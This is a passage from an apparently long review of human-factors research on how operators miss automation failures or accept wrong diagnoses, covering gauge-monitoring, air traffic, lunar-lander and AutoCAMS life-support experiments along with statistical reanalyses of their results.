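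Interruptions are another form of load. In *Number of Interrupting Events Influences Response Time in Multitasking* (2024), the number of interruptions affected how quickly people responded but not how much they trusted the automation. With a short deadline, some of the slower responses might have counted as misses. The same tasks presumably also load some people more than others. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) examines this in simulated air traffic control.

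It is uncertain how far the Old Dominion results apply to highly reliable automation. In a conference presentation, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025), Yusuke Yamani, who supervised Sato's thesis, pointed out that the earlier experiments used automation with unrealistically high error rates of about 30 per cent. People who get a false alarm every few minutes have good reason to distrust the system, and harder steering may affect them differently from operators whose alarms are almost always right. Yamani's group has since begun studying highly reliable automation for a new class of small passenger aircraft, with data entry as the competing task.

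### Too little to do

Removing competing work should reduce misses if that work causes them, but a person with very little to do may get bored and stop paying attention. Thackray and Touchstone asked their students to rate, on a nine-point scale, how they felt before and after the two hours of monitoring. Average boredom rose from 3.1 to 6.1 and tiredness from 5.0 to 6.9, while attentiveness fell from 6.8 to 5.2. The changes did not differ significantly between students with and without the computer. These changes and the late misses in both groups show that long monitoring can wear people down even without automation.

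It is less clear that the students had too little to do. They rated the task as moderately difficult, and Thackray and Touchstone blamed the decline on the fatigue of watching a crowded display. The pairs became harder to find, but the Xs, which were visible at a glance, did not. The students evidently kept looking at the numbers but seem to have become worse at comparing altitudes.

An off-centre pointer is more like the Xs than like a pair of matching altitudes, which may be why people who had only the gauges to watch kept detecting nearly every failure for two hours. They also had regular practice at catching failures, because even the more reliable version of the gauge automation failed 12 times an hour, whereas the air traffic computer failed once an hour. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how well an operator with no other work would notice a single failure after a long period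 of correct operation.

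## What happens when the automation fails only once?

The gauge automation in the 1993 experiments failed so often that people supervising it may behave differently from people whose equipment nearly always works. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on operators' attention, mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. Someone who used such a system for 1,000 hours a year would encounter a failure once in 10,000 years on average. Among 10,000 such operators, there would be about one failure a year, and it would almost certainly be the first that the person on duty had encountered.

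Frequent failures remind people to check, so miss rates in the gauge experiments could be lower than those with real equipment. To test this, several experimenters have built tasks in which the automation fails only once.

### One failure in half an hour

Molloy and Parasuraman ran the first of these experiments with the gauge task, in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). One group steered, managed fuel and monitored the automated engine gauges. A second group monitored only the gauges. A third did a simple vigilance task, watching for a difference between lines on a screen. Each of the two 30-minute sessions had one failure, in either the first or the last ten minutes.

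About half of the people doing all three tasks detected the failure, and fewer detected it when it came late in the session. Most of the people who monitored only the gauges detected it, and they did equally well whether it came early or late. The people watching the lines also did worse late in the session.

A miss rate of about half is no higher than the 67 per cent that Parasuraman and colleagues found under constant reliability, when participants faced dozens of failures. Making failures rare did not obviously lead operators to miss a larger share of them. But the participants who faced only one failure had supervised the automation for less than an hour in total, even when it failed in the second session. That is hardly long enough to develop the habits of someone who has used a system for years.

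The drop in detection late in the session could have two causes. Participants with three tasks may have shown a *vigilance decrement*, which psychologists have known about since the 1940s: people who watch for rare signals detect fewer of them as time passes. The task with the lines has no automation to trust, so the decline there must come from the watching itself. Participants with three tasks may instead have learned that the computer was dependable and looked at the gauges less. People who had only the gauges showed no measurable decline over half an hour, which complicates the first explanation. If an off-centre pointer is easy to spot even for a tired person, the people with three tasks probably missed late failures because they were looking at the gauges less often.

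Molloy and Parasuraman also found that people doing all three tasks monitored less well for the single automation failure than for engine malfunctions under manual control. But the two conditions differed in how often people had to respond, as well as in whether the task was automated. People controlling the gauges by hand had to respond to every malfunction, while those backing up the computer had to respond to only one in half an hour. Because people are worse at detecting rare signals even without automation, a stricter comparison would use manual control with a single malfunction in half an hour.

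### Near-perfect automation

In *Near-Perfect Automation* (2023), Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues had 73 people supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes: it failed to report one target and raised one false alarm. Only 34 per cent of participants correctly identified the unreported target, while 67 per cent identified the false alarm.

The miss rate for the unreported target was 66 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Participants overlooked it twice as often as they did the false alarm, close to the ratio of two and a half that a team with some of the same members found in 2019 with much less reliable displays. A false alarm gives the operator something to look at and reject, whereas nothing on the screen prompts a check when the automation fails to report a target. All 73 participants had the automation, so the experiment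 doesn't show how many would have missed the same target without it.

Participants' trust in the automation rose if they did not detect its mistakes and fell if they did. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, found that trust rose and monitoring got worse as reliability increased. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, a dissertation that apparently covers the same two experiments, adds that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, monitored less well overall. Misses also increase trust, because a person who misses a failure has seen only flawless automation, so these correlations do not establish that trust causes misses.

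The eye movements that Foroughi and colleagues recorded raise a similar problem. People who detected the failures looked at the centre feed longer and more often. Those who detected the false alarm also scanned in a more complex pattern than those who missed it, but the researchers measured this over the two minutes centred on the failure. Half of that period came after the failure began, so some of the added complexity may have come from people searching after they had already noticed that something was wrong.

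Bailey and Scerbo's participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. An automated system also monitored these displays and normally indicated and resolved any critical state. The researchers varied the system's reliability and also tested whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. They concluded that realistic levels of reliability "severely impaired" monitoring, and that monitoring declined further as people gained experience with the system.

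Participants also monitored the more cognitively demanding displays less well, and complexity was among the most important influences on their performance, according to the dissertation. On demanding displays, monitoring kept getting worse with experience. The four gauges of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery are among the easiest displays to check, so an operator who has to compare several readings to notice a fault will probably miss more single failures than the gauge experiments suggest.

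### What the operator was relying on

In simulated air traffic control, the miss rate for a single failure varies greatly with what the automation was doing before it failed. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, compared two kinds of automation for handling conflicts, in which aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. A highlighter marked conflicts and near-misses but left the participant to resolve the conflicts, while a resolver handled the conflicts itself. The researchers divided 192 people among four conditions, and the automation failed once for each person.

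| Automation provided | What failed | Miss rate, compared with the resolver alone |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver | Resolver | – |
| Both | Resolver only | 8 points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighter | Highlighter | 42 points higher |

These differences imply minimum miss rates, because a miss rate cannot be below zero. People with only the resolver must have missed at least 8 per cent of the failures, people with only the highlighter at least half, and people whose highlighter and resolver failed together at least 23 per cent.

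Bowden and colleagues suggest that participants over-relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. A person who has learned to look for coloured aircraft will tend to treat an uncoloured pair as safe. When the highlighter kept working and only the resolver failed, participants noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had only a resolver. The accuracy gain of 8 percentage points is less certain, because it is a difference of only about four people between groups of 48.

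The result for the highlighter is surprising because researchers usually find that people cope worse with a failure when the automation has been doing more of the work. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found this pattern with a similar pair of aids in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. Their 204 participants each worked through three 30-minute scenarios in which the automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts (80 per cent). When the automation missed a conflict, participants with the highlighter resolved it faster than those with the resolver.

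The two findings are compatible because response times cover only the conflicts that people caught, so a group can respond quickly and still miss many. The number of failures may also matter. People who use a highlighter and meet two or three failures have a chance to learn that an uncoloured pair can be dangerous, but someone who meets only one failure has not had that chance.

Because each participant experienced six failures, Griffiths and colleagues could also compare the same person's performance at different times, which is impossible with only one failure each. They asked participants about their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement every three minutes. Participants resolved fewer of the conflicts the automation missed after reporting more workload or fatigue than usual. Higher trust than usual went with better accuracy, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple account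 of complacency. An alert sounded whenever two aircraft came too close, so participants found out about their misses. A run of misses could therefore have lowered their trust, whereas in *Near-Perfect Automation* trust rose among those who missed the failures.

### Does the level of reliability matter?

If rare failures are harder to detect, people should also miss more of them as constant reliability rises. The evidence from the gauge task is inconsistent. In 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between 87.5 and 56.25 per cent reliability. Bagheri and Jamieson found a significant difference in their 2004 replication, and Singh and colleagues also found that the reliability level affected detection.

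May, Molloy and Parasuraman varied reliability more systematically in 1993. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a later article introducing a questionnaire, reports that people in what is evidently this experiment detected more failures when reliability was lower, but even at low reliability they did worse than under manual control. This makes it harder to blame misses entirely on excessive trust, since few people would trust automation that fails much of the time. Busy people may give a task less attention simply because a computer is responsible for it.

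Results from a lunar landing simulation match those of the gauge experiments that found a difference. In *Level of automation and failure frequency effects on simulated lunar lander performance* (2014), participants were more likely to identify and diagnose failures correctly when failures were more frequent, regardless of how much of the landing was automated. The experimenters separated sensitivity, the ability to tell a failure from normal operation, from readiness to report one, and concluded that frequent failures improved sensitivity. More frequent failures also give people more practice at diagnosing them, which could explain part of the improvement.

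Across experiments, however, the frequency of failures is a poor guide to the miss rate.

| Experiment | Work | Automation failures per hour | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauges, constant reliability (1993) | Gauges, steering and fuel | 12 or 42 | 67% |
| Search feeds (2023) | Three feeds | 3 | 66% for the unreported target, 33% for the false alarm |
| Gauges, single failure (1996) | Gauges, steering and fuel | 2 | About half |
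| Radar (1989) | Radar only | 1 | 12.5% |

The experiment with the rarest failures, Thackray and Touchstone's radar task, had the lowest miss rate, but its participants had no other work and had 90 seconds to respond. Experiments differ enough in workload, displays and deadlines to hide any effect of rarity in comparisons between them. Only experiments that vary how often the automation fails and keep everything else the same can show that effect.

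### Why one failure is hard to interpret

When the automation fails only once, it is hard, even in a careful experiment, to separate the effect of rarity from the effects of time on task and reliability. If malfunctions arrive at the rate of the 1993 gauge experiments, 16 every ten minutes, and the computer handles all but one of the 48 in a half-hour session, its reliability is 47/48, or 97.9 per cent, whenever the failure occurs. But a participant who encounters the failure after five minutes has seen the computer handle about 8 malfunctions, while one who encounters it after 25 minutes has seen it handle about 40 and has also been working five times as long.

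The person's experience of the automation before the failure is perfect in both cases, so the reliability figure for the session describes something that the participant has not yet seen. What differs is the amount of evidence. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. For someone who starts with no other information, the estimated chance that the automation will fail on the next malfunction after $n$ correct responses is

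$$\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

After 8 correct responses, the estimated chance of a failure is 10 per cent, and after 40 it is 2.4 per cent. A participant who stayed fully alert might therefore check less often towards the end because failure seemed less likely. A tired participant would also miss more late failures, so a drop in detection between the first and last ten minutes is consistent with either explanation.

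Rest breaks offer one way to tell whether operators miss a failure because watching has tired them or because they have learned that the automation rarely fails. Fatigue should lift at least partly between sessions, while knowledge of the automation's record should carry over. Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring declined as operators gained experience with the system, which fits learning somewhat better than fatigue within a session. The decline could also reflect growing boredom with the whole experiment, which a break might not cure.

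An experimenter can also vary how many malfunctions the automation handles in a fixed time. If it handled 8 malfunctions in 25 minutes for one group and 40 for another, both groups would be equally tired when it failed. But the second group would have seen many more pointers move, so the task would not be quite the same. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, instead examined the effect of the reliability people expected, rather than the reliability they experienced. Expectations matter because an operator of near-perfect equipment has little direct experience of failure and has to rely on what the manufacturer or a trainer says.

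All these designs need many participants. An experimenter who gives each person one failure needs about 93 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference between detection rates of 50 and 30 per cent. Comparing individual conditions in an experiment that crosses two levels of time with two levels of experience would take more than 370 people. The 73 people in *Near-Perfect Automation* are enough to estimate one miss rate reasonably well but too few to test explanations for it.

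### Is the first failure special?

Wickens and Xu argued in 2002 that the first automation failure causes a sharper drop in trust and reliance than later ones. According to this *first-failure hypothesis*, people who have seen the automation work only correctly rely on it heavily and notice its first failure late or not at all. Once they have noticed a failure, they check more and handle the next one better. If this is right, experiments that average over many failures underestimate the miss rate for the first.

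The evidence for a first-failure effect is mixed. Researchers have cited Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment and a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in support, while a 2002 experiment by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu counts against it. Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment is ambiguous. Students aided by the computer were slower than unaided students to notice the first failure but not measurably slower to notice the second, which looks like a first-failure effect. But the gap closed mainly because the unaided students slowed down. The first failure may have made the aided students more careful and so protected them from the same decline, but it is equally possible that the second failure was hard for everybody to notice.

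In another air traffic experiment, the researcher expected one failure to make participants more cautious, so she had them complete a second scenario in which the automation failed again, she told General Aviation News (2009). But those with higher levels of automation still understood the traffic less well and took longer to detect the second failure. *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, a thesis that seems to come from the same research, attributes slow detection after a failure to participants knowing less about aircraft altitudes and destinations. Even more cautious operators who have not been following the altitudes have to work them out before they can see a conflict.

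But she described a comparison between groups. People with more automation could have been slower than the others at both failures while everyone improved from the first to the second. A direct test would compare the same people's first and second failures, and give other people their first failure at the later time to control for fatigue. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a related design in *Misuse of automation*. They varied how long people worked with a fault-diagnosis aid before it failed and whether that failure was their first or second.

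The hypothesis also depends on people noticing the first failure, and in many of these tasks most people don't. Suppose 66 per cent miss it, the same share that missed the unreported target in *Near-Perfect Automation*, and get no feedback. Even if everyone who caught the first failure also caught the second, and the others still had a 66 per cent chance of missing it, the overall miss rate would fall only to $0.66\times 0.66$, or 44 per cent. It would probably fall less than that, because people who missed the first failure are likely to check less often than those who caught it.

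This may be why the constant-high participants in the original gauge experiment did not recover after their first few failures. An alert after every miss, like the one in Griffiths and colleagues' simulation, would let everyone experience a first failure, including people who had not been looking.

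## How often do plant operators miss a fault that the alarm did not report?

An unnoticed fault in a process plant persists and pushes a pressure or gas concentration further from its proper value, whereas a missed gauge fault corrects itself. The clearest figures on how often people miss plant faults come from an experiment with 23 engineering students in Berlin.

### A cabin that runs itself

The students ran AutoCAMS, which simulates the life-support system of a spacecraft. It grew out of a simulation that Hockey, Wastell and Sauer used in *Effects of Sleep-Deprivation and User-Interface on Complex Performance* (1998) to study how lack of sleep affects people in charge of an automated plant. According to *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*, the software was originally for the European Space Agency, which wanted to study performance and mental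 stress in a closed cabin.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes version 2.0 in detail. Five subsystems control oxygen, nitrogen (which sets the cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Each normally stays within its target range without help. Nine faults can occur in the oxygen and nitrogen subsystems. For example, a valve can leak, block or stick open, or a sensor can give false readings.

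Suppose an oxygen valve starts to leak and the automation works as it should:

1. A red master alarm comes on, and an automated aid displays a diagnosis. In some versions it also lists the actions to take.
2. The operator can verify the diagnosis by clicking on a tank, a flow meter or a graph of recent readings. Each click shows the data for only 10 seconds. Two to four readings are enough to check most diagnoses.
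3. The operator picks a repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator has to control the oxygen by hand.
4. If the order was right, the alarm turns green and the subsystem runs itself again. If it was wrong, the alarm stays red and the operator has to keep controlling the oxygen by hand until a correct repair is complete.

As side tasks, the operator also writes down the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds and clicks on a connection symbol as soon as it appears, which happens at unpredictable times.

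When the aid fails to report a fault, neither the alarm nor the diagnosis appears. The operator can find the leak only by opening the readings and noticing that something is wrong.

### Two silent failures in 100 minutes

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested 24 students on an earlier version of AutoCAMS and excluded one who did not follow the instructions for detecting faults. In a four-hour session on the first day, the students practised finding and managing faults by hand. On the second day, they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check the system.

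For half the students, the information group, the aid reported all ten practice faults correctly, so they knew about its failures only from the warning. For the other half, the experience group, it reported eight and gave no alarm for two. To make sure these students noticed both missed alarms, the researchers had them record every fault and gave them feedback after each 20 minutes of practice.

Both groups then ran the plant for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled 11 of them correctly. It gave no alarm for faults 10 and 13, and it reported fault 14 but misdiagnosed it.

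| Group | Silent failure | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | First (fault 10) | 8 of 10 | 80% | 44–97% |
| Information | Second (fault 13) | 2 of 9 | 22.2% | 3–60% |
| Experience | First (fault 10) | 2 of 11 | 18.2% | 2–52% |
| Experience | Second (fault 13) | 2 of 11 | 18.2% | 2–52% |

Bahner and colleagues give only percentages, but the counts can be worked out. No group had more than 12 people, so 18.2 per cent must be 2 of 11 and 22.2 per cent must be 2 of 9. Eighty per cent could be 8 of 10 or 4 of 5, but only 8 of 10 fits the reported p-value of below 0.01. Compared with 2 of 11, 8 of 10 gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.007, while 4 of 5 gives 0.036.

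These counts cover only 21 people at the first silent failure and 20 at the second, although the analysis included 23. Bahner and colleagues do not explain why the others are missing. Their absence makes little difference to the main result, because even if everyone missing from the first count had gone against the trend, the p-value for the difference between the groups would still be about 0.03.

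### What 21 people can show

The intervals in the table are exact binomial ones. The lower end of each is the miss rate at which a result at least as high as the one observed would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. For 8 misses out of 10, it is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=8}^{10}\binom{10}{i}p^i(1-p)^{10-i}=0.025,$$

which is 0.44. The upper end comes from the same calculation for a result at least as low.

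Even if the true miss rate were 44 per cent, a general warning would still leave many people unprepared for the first silent failure. The difference between the groups at that failure, 62 percentage points, is too large to be due to chance, though the true difference could be from about 20 to 80 points.

The data provide much less information about people who have already met a silent failure. Their miss rate could be as low as 5 per cent or as high as 50. Bahner and colleagues note that the difference between the groups disappeared at the second failure, but with only 9 and 11 people in the groups, a difference of 30 percentage points or more could have gone undetected. Two of the 11 people in the experience group missed each fault, but it is unclear whether they were the same two, so between two and four people missed at least one.

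The information group's improvement, from eight misses to two, looks like the first-failure effect that Wickens and Xu proposed, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the percentages. In the most favourable case, six people missed the first fault and caught the second, and nobody caught the first and missed the second. If people were equally likely to change in either direction, all six would change in the same direction one time in 32. Fault 13 may also have been easier to spot than fault 10, although the experience group did no better on it.

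If the improvement is real, it may be because the faults persisted. Participants who missed fault 10 at first could still discover it later and learn that the aid could miss faults, a chance that the gauge task did not offer.

Some of the experience group's advantage may come from extra practice at looking for faults rather than from having seen the aid fail. Bahner and colleagues describe the record-keeping and feedback only for the experience group. If the information group did not get them, it had less of this practice.

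### When does a slow fault count as missed?

Bahner and colleagues counted an omission error if the participant had not clicked an icon to activate the alarm mode before a reading went beyond the outer boundary of its target range. The gauge task instead had a fixed deadline of ten seconds.

The time allowed therefore depends on the fault. A fast leak leaves less time than a slow one, so the miss rates for faults 10 and 13 may differ partly because one reading reached its limit sooner. A participant who finds a fault late, but before the reading reaches its limit, gets full credit. This scoring is closer to what matters in a real plant, where a delay may do no harm if the operator still acts in time. It also means the 80 per cent miss rate excludes participants who were only a few seconds slow to notice a harmless drift.

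The criterion for detection was also lenient in another way. Participants only had to click on the icon, so someone who suspected trouble would get credit even without knowing which valve was leaking. Bahner and colleagues do not report how often people activated the alarm mode when nothing was wrong, which would show how much of the experience group's success came from greater readiness to suspect a fault.

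The experiment also had no baseline group that ran the plant with neither the aid nor an alarm, so some of the eight people who missed fault 10 might have missed it even without the aid. The manual group in Manzey and colleagues' 2012 experiment can't serve as that baseline, because its members had to diagnose faults themselves but the master alarm still alerted them when a fault occurred.

### Fourteen requests a minute

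Bahner and colleagues also recorded how often participants asked for data during the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when nothing was wrong. The information group made 14.43 requests a minute and the experience group made 19.06, a difference that was only just significant. This fits the idea that people who have experienced faults that the alarm did not report check more and so miss fewer of them.

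But 14 requests a minute is frequent checking. Version 2.0 has at least nine readings to open: tank levels and flow rates for two gases, and a graph for each of the five subsystems. If the earlier version was similar and participants spread their requests evenly, the information group would have opened each reading about every 37 seconds and the experience group about every 28. That small difference seems unlikely to have raised the miss rate from 18 to 80 per cent by itself, unless fault 10 reached its limit within about a minute.

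Participants might have clicked mostly on a few familiar readings, or opened the right graph without recognising a slow drift as a fault. The request count cannot distinguish these cases because every click counts equally. Without a standard for how many requests are enough, the count can show that one group checked less than another, but not that either checked too little. By Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, the count alone is therefore not enough to call the misses complacent.

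Participants who caught the first silent failure had not asked for significantly more data than those who missed it, so this comparison does not support the idea that people who check more often miss fewer failures. But with only 21 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, about 1.3 standard deviations.

Competing work is also unlikely to explain the high miss rate. Between faults, participants only had to record a reading and click a symbol, which is much less demanding than steering and managing fuel. Operators may easily miss a fault they can see only by clicking, even when they have time to look. This agrees with Bailey and Scerbo's finding that people monitored complex displays less well.

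Experiencing a particular kind of failure did change how people checked for that kind. But silent failures in training did not make the experience group verify the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, in which people who had met wrong diagnoses in training did not check more during periods without an alarm. An operator who has caught an aid in a wrong diagnosis may therefore be no better prepared for a fault that the aid never reports.

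### Why the pasteurisation plants give few miss rates

Other researchers were studying trust in simulated plants before AutoCAMS existed. In his doctoral research under Neville Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), John Lee ran four experiments with a simulated, partly automated plant for pasteurising milk. Operators could leave each of three controllers on automatic or control it by hand. They rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in running the plant themselves. Lee and Moray also published papers on trust and manual control in 1992 and 1994.

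Lee found that these two ratings, together with each person's general preference for manual or automatic control, explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much people used the automatic controllers. A fault also affected trust over several later trials. These results describe how people choose between manual and automatic control, not whether they notice that the automation has failed.

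To calculate a miss rate, a researcher needs to know how many times the automation failed while an operator was relying on it, and in how many of those cases the operator responded in time. Both numbers are hard to get from this kind of plant. Some of Lee's faults were continuous, so operators had no single deadline for responding. Operators could also switch off a controller they distrusted, so any miss rate would come disproportionately from those who trusted the automation, and it would change if different people chose to use it.

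Lee's fourth experiment comes closest to addressing missed faults. Operators looked more often at automation they did not trust, and certain sequences of checks were associated with poor performance. The second finding suggests that the order of checks may matter as well as their number, and a count of requests would not show that order.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, studied trust and manual intervention in a similar simulation. Bahner and colleagues cite them as showing that distrust of one function spreads to others, which seems to conflict with the Berlin results. The two results may be compatible, because Muir and Moray asked people about their trust, while Bahner and colleagues counted clicks. People could feel less confident in a whole system but change only the checks that had already proved necessary.

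Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the pasteurisation plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students. She measured trust, a performance score, the number of manual actions and the share of time that the pump ran automatically, but again not a miss rate. Her results contradicted Muir and Moray's account of how trust grows, in which people start with faith in a machine and only later judge it by its dependability and predictability. In her experiments, dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, likewise found that faith was not the best predictor.

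### Later plant and control-room experiments

Studying silent failures in a plant takes a lot of participants' time. Bahner and colleagues needed two four-hour sessions from each of 24 students to get 41 usable observations, or nearly five hours per observation. Estimating a miss rate of around 80 per cent to within 10 percentage points would take about 60 people in a single group. The later AutoCAMS experiments by Reichenbach and colleagues, and by Manzey and colleagues, concentrated on wrong diagnoses, where the alarm does come on.

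Other process-control experiments have taken the aid away at a critical moment. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, participants first dealt with several routine faults. Then a fault occurred just as the aid for diagnosing and managing faults failed, and participants diagnosed and managed that fault significantly worse. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared missing advice with wrong advice the first time the automation failed after a period of working correctly. Missing advice differs from a missing alarm because the operator still knows that something is wrong and has to work out the cause, whereas an operator who gets no alarm has no reason to start looking.

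Recent control-room experiments have tested AI support that may warn operators of trouble before the alarm does. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), participants ran a simulated formaldehyde plant, and one group had a suggestion box that gave the cause of a predicted failure before any alarm came on. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared operators with AI support to operators with only prioritised alarms and digital procedures. The AI group reacted faster in two scenarios and was more accurate in one of them. In a more complex scenario, it acknowledged more alarms but otherwise did no better.

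These measure how people respond to alarms that come on. To find out how often operators miss a fault, researchers would have to stage one that neither the alarm nor the AI support reports. Early suggestions from the AI could make such a fault harder to catch, because an operator who usually gets a suggestion before the alarm may take the absence of both as strong evidence that the plant is healthy. Bowden and colleagues' air traffic experiment gives some reason for concern, because people whose aid normally highlighted conflicts missed at least half of those it failed to highlight.

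## How often do plant operators accept a wrong diagnosis?

When the aid raises the alarm but gives the wrong diagnosis, the operator can check the diagnosis before acting on it, but many don't check well enough. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, 74 per cent of the students (17 of 23) ordered the wrong repair that the aid suggested for the last fault. In other experiments with AutoCAMS, the rate of such commission errors ranged from under 5 per cent to 50 per cent.

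### Eighteen correct diagnoses, then a wrong one

To measure how many of these errors the aid causes, an experimenter needs a group that diagnoses the same fault without it. Manzey and colleagues included such a group in the first of two experiments in their 2012 article. They trained 56 engineering students for a day, and the students then ran the plant for five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone diagnosed the faults by hand in the first and last blocks. In the middle three, 42 students had an aid and the other 14 did not. The aid diagnosed the 18 regular faults in those blocks correctly, but it misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

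| Group (14 students each) | What the aid did | Wrong diagnosis of the extra fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | No aid | 1 (7.1%) |
| Least automated | Gave a diagnosis | 6 (42.9%) |
| Medium | Also listed the actions to take | 7 (50%) |
| Most automated | Also carried out the actions once the student confirmed | 5 (35.7%) |

Across the three groups with an aid, 18 of the 42 students (43 per cent) followed the wrong diagnosis. That is 36 percentage points more than the manual group's error rate, give or take about 20 points. The extra fault was not unusually hard, since the manual group got about 91 per cent of the other faults right in the same three blocks. The manual group had also had more practice at diagnosing by hand, but that can explain only a little of the gap, because the other three groups had already diagnosed 81 to 86 per cent of faults correctly in the first block, before they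 had the aid.

Manzey and colleagues had expected the more automated aids to cause more commission errors. They cite an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots wrong information about ice on the aircraft. The pilots did worse than they would have without an aid, and the harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do. The Berlin students showed no such pattern, but the experiment could easily have missed one. The largest gap between the aids was two people, or 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 36 points.

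Despite these errors, the aid helped overall. When its diagnosis was correct, students ordered the right repair almost every time. As with misses, the share of all faults that lead to a wrong repair order is therefore about $(1-r)c$, where $r$ is the aid's reliability and $c$ is the commission error rate. With $c$ at 43 per cent, the aid would have to get about one diagnosis in five wrong for this share to reach the manual group's 9 per cent. Students would probably check such an unreliable aid more carefully, so it could be wrong even more often before they did better without it. This comparison treats all wrong repairs as equally harmful, but in a real plant some would do more harm than others.

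### How the verification score works

Since operators have to click to see a reading, the computer's log shows what a student looked up before accepting a diagnosis. The Berlin researchers turned the log into a *verification score*. They first worked out which checks each diagnosis requires, and then calculated

$$V=\frac{\text{required checks made}}{\text{checks required}}.$$

Checks count only if they come after the alarm and before the first repair order. The simplest faults require two readings, and faults of medium complexity require three or four. The most complex require two readings and two control interventions to find out which of two possible faults has occurred. A student who opens three of four required readings scores 0.75.

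The score depends on which readings count as required. Bahner and colleagues counted every reading relevant to a diagnosis, and their students opened about 60 per cent of them. Manzey and colleagues scored relevant readings separately from those necessary to confirm the diagnosis. Their students opened fewer relevant readings as the session went on but kept making about 93.5 per cent of the necessary checks. They seem to have learned which readings they could skip. Because the two percentages are based on different lists, they aren't evidence that one group was much more careful than the other.

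Students made 97.6 per cent of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1 per cent for the most complex. The decline was steepest with the most automated aid, because students using it tended to open the readings but skip the interventions. These students also ordered the correct repair faster, in 21 seconds on average against about 28 with the other two aids, although all three aids displayed the same diagnosis.

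A high average rate of checking can hide incomplete checks. Someone who skips one of four necessary readings on every fourth fault takes almost 94 per cent of the readings but leaves a quarter of the diagnoses unconfirmed. If the skipped reading is the one that contradicts the aid, the other three won't reveal that the diagnosis is wrong.

### After one earlier mistake by the aid

Reichenbach and colleagues first published the 2012 article's second experiment in 2010. Both publications describe 88 engineering students, 65 men and 23 women, and give identical error counts and test statistics, so they report the same data. All the students had the most automated aid. For half of them, it misdiagnosed the first fault. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. The researchers told everyone to expect five blocks so that no one could guess when the session would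 end.

| Earlier wrong diagnosis | Erred after 5 correct diagnoses | Erred after 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.5%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Reichenbach and colleagues report a significant difference between students with and without earlier experience of a wrong diagnosis (p < 0.03). Fisher's exact test, which is safer with so few errors, gives p = 0.049, so the evidence is weaker than the reported value suggests. Data on how thoroughly the students checked the diagnoses also support a difference. In the two groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen the aid err made 97.4 per cent of the necessary checks, and the others made 92 per cent. The students who had seen it err trusted it much less after its first mistake, and their trust slowly recovered, but they kept checking thoroughly.

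The alarm stays red after a wrong repair, so even a student who accepts the aid's first mistake finds out about a minute later. Nearly everyone may therefore become more cautious after a single wrong diagnosis. In the gauge task, by contrast, only participants who catch a failure can learn from it.

Students who met their first wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones erred half as often as those who met it after 5. The opposite would be expected if a long run of correct diagnoses made people complacent. But the difference was only three people, or 14 percentage points with a margin of error of 23. It was not statistically significant, and a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

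### Three routes to the same error

Most commission errors in Bahner and colleagues' experiment followed incomplete checking. About 80 per cent of the students who erred had skipped at least some of the necessary readings. They had also checked less on the first nine faults, when the aid was still right, opening 49 per cent of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89 per cent among students who later caught the wrong diagnosis.

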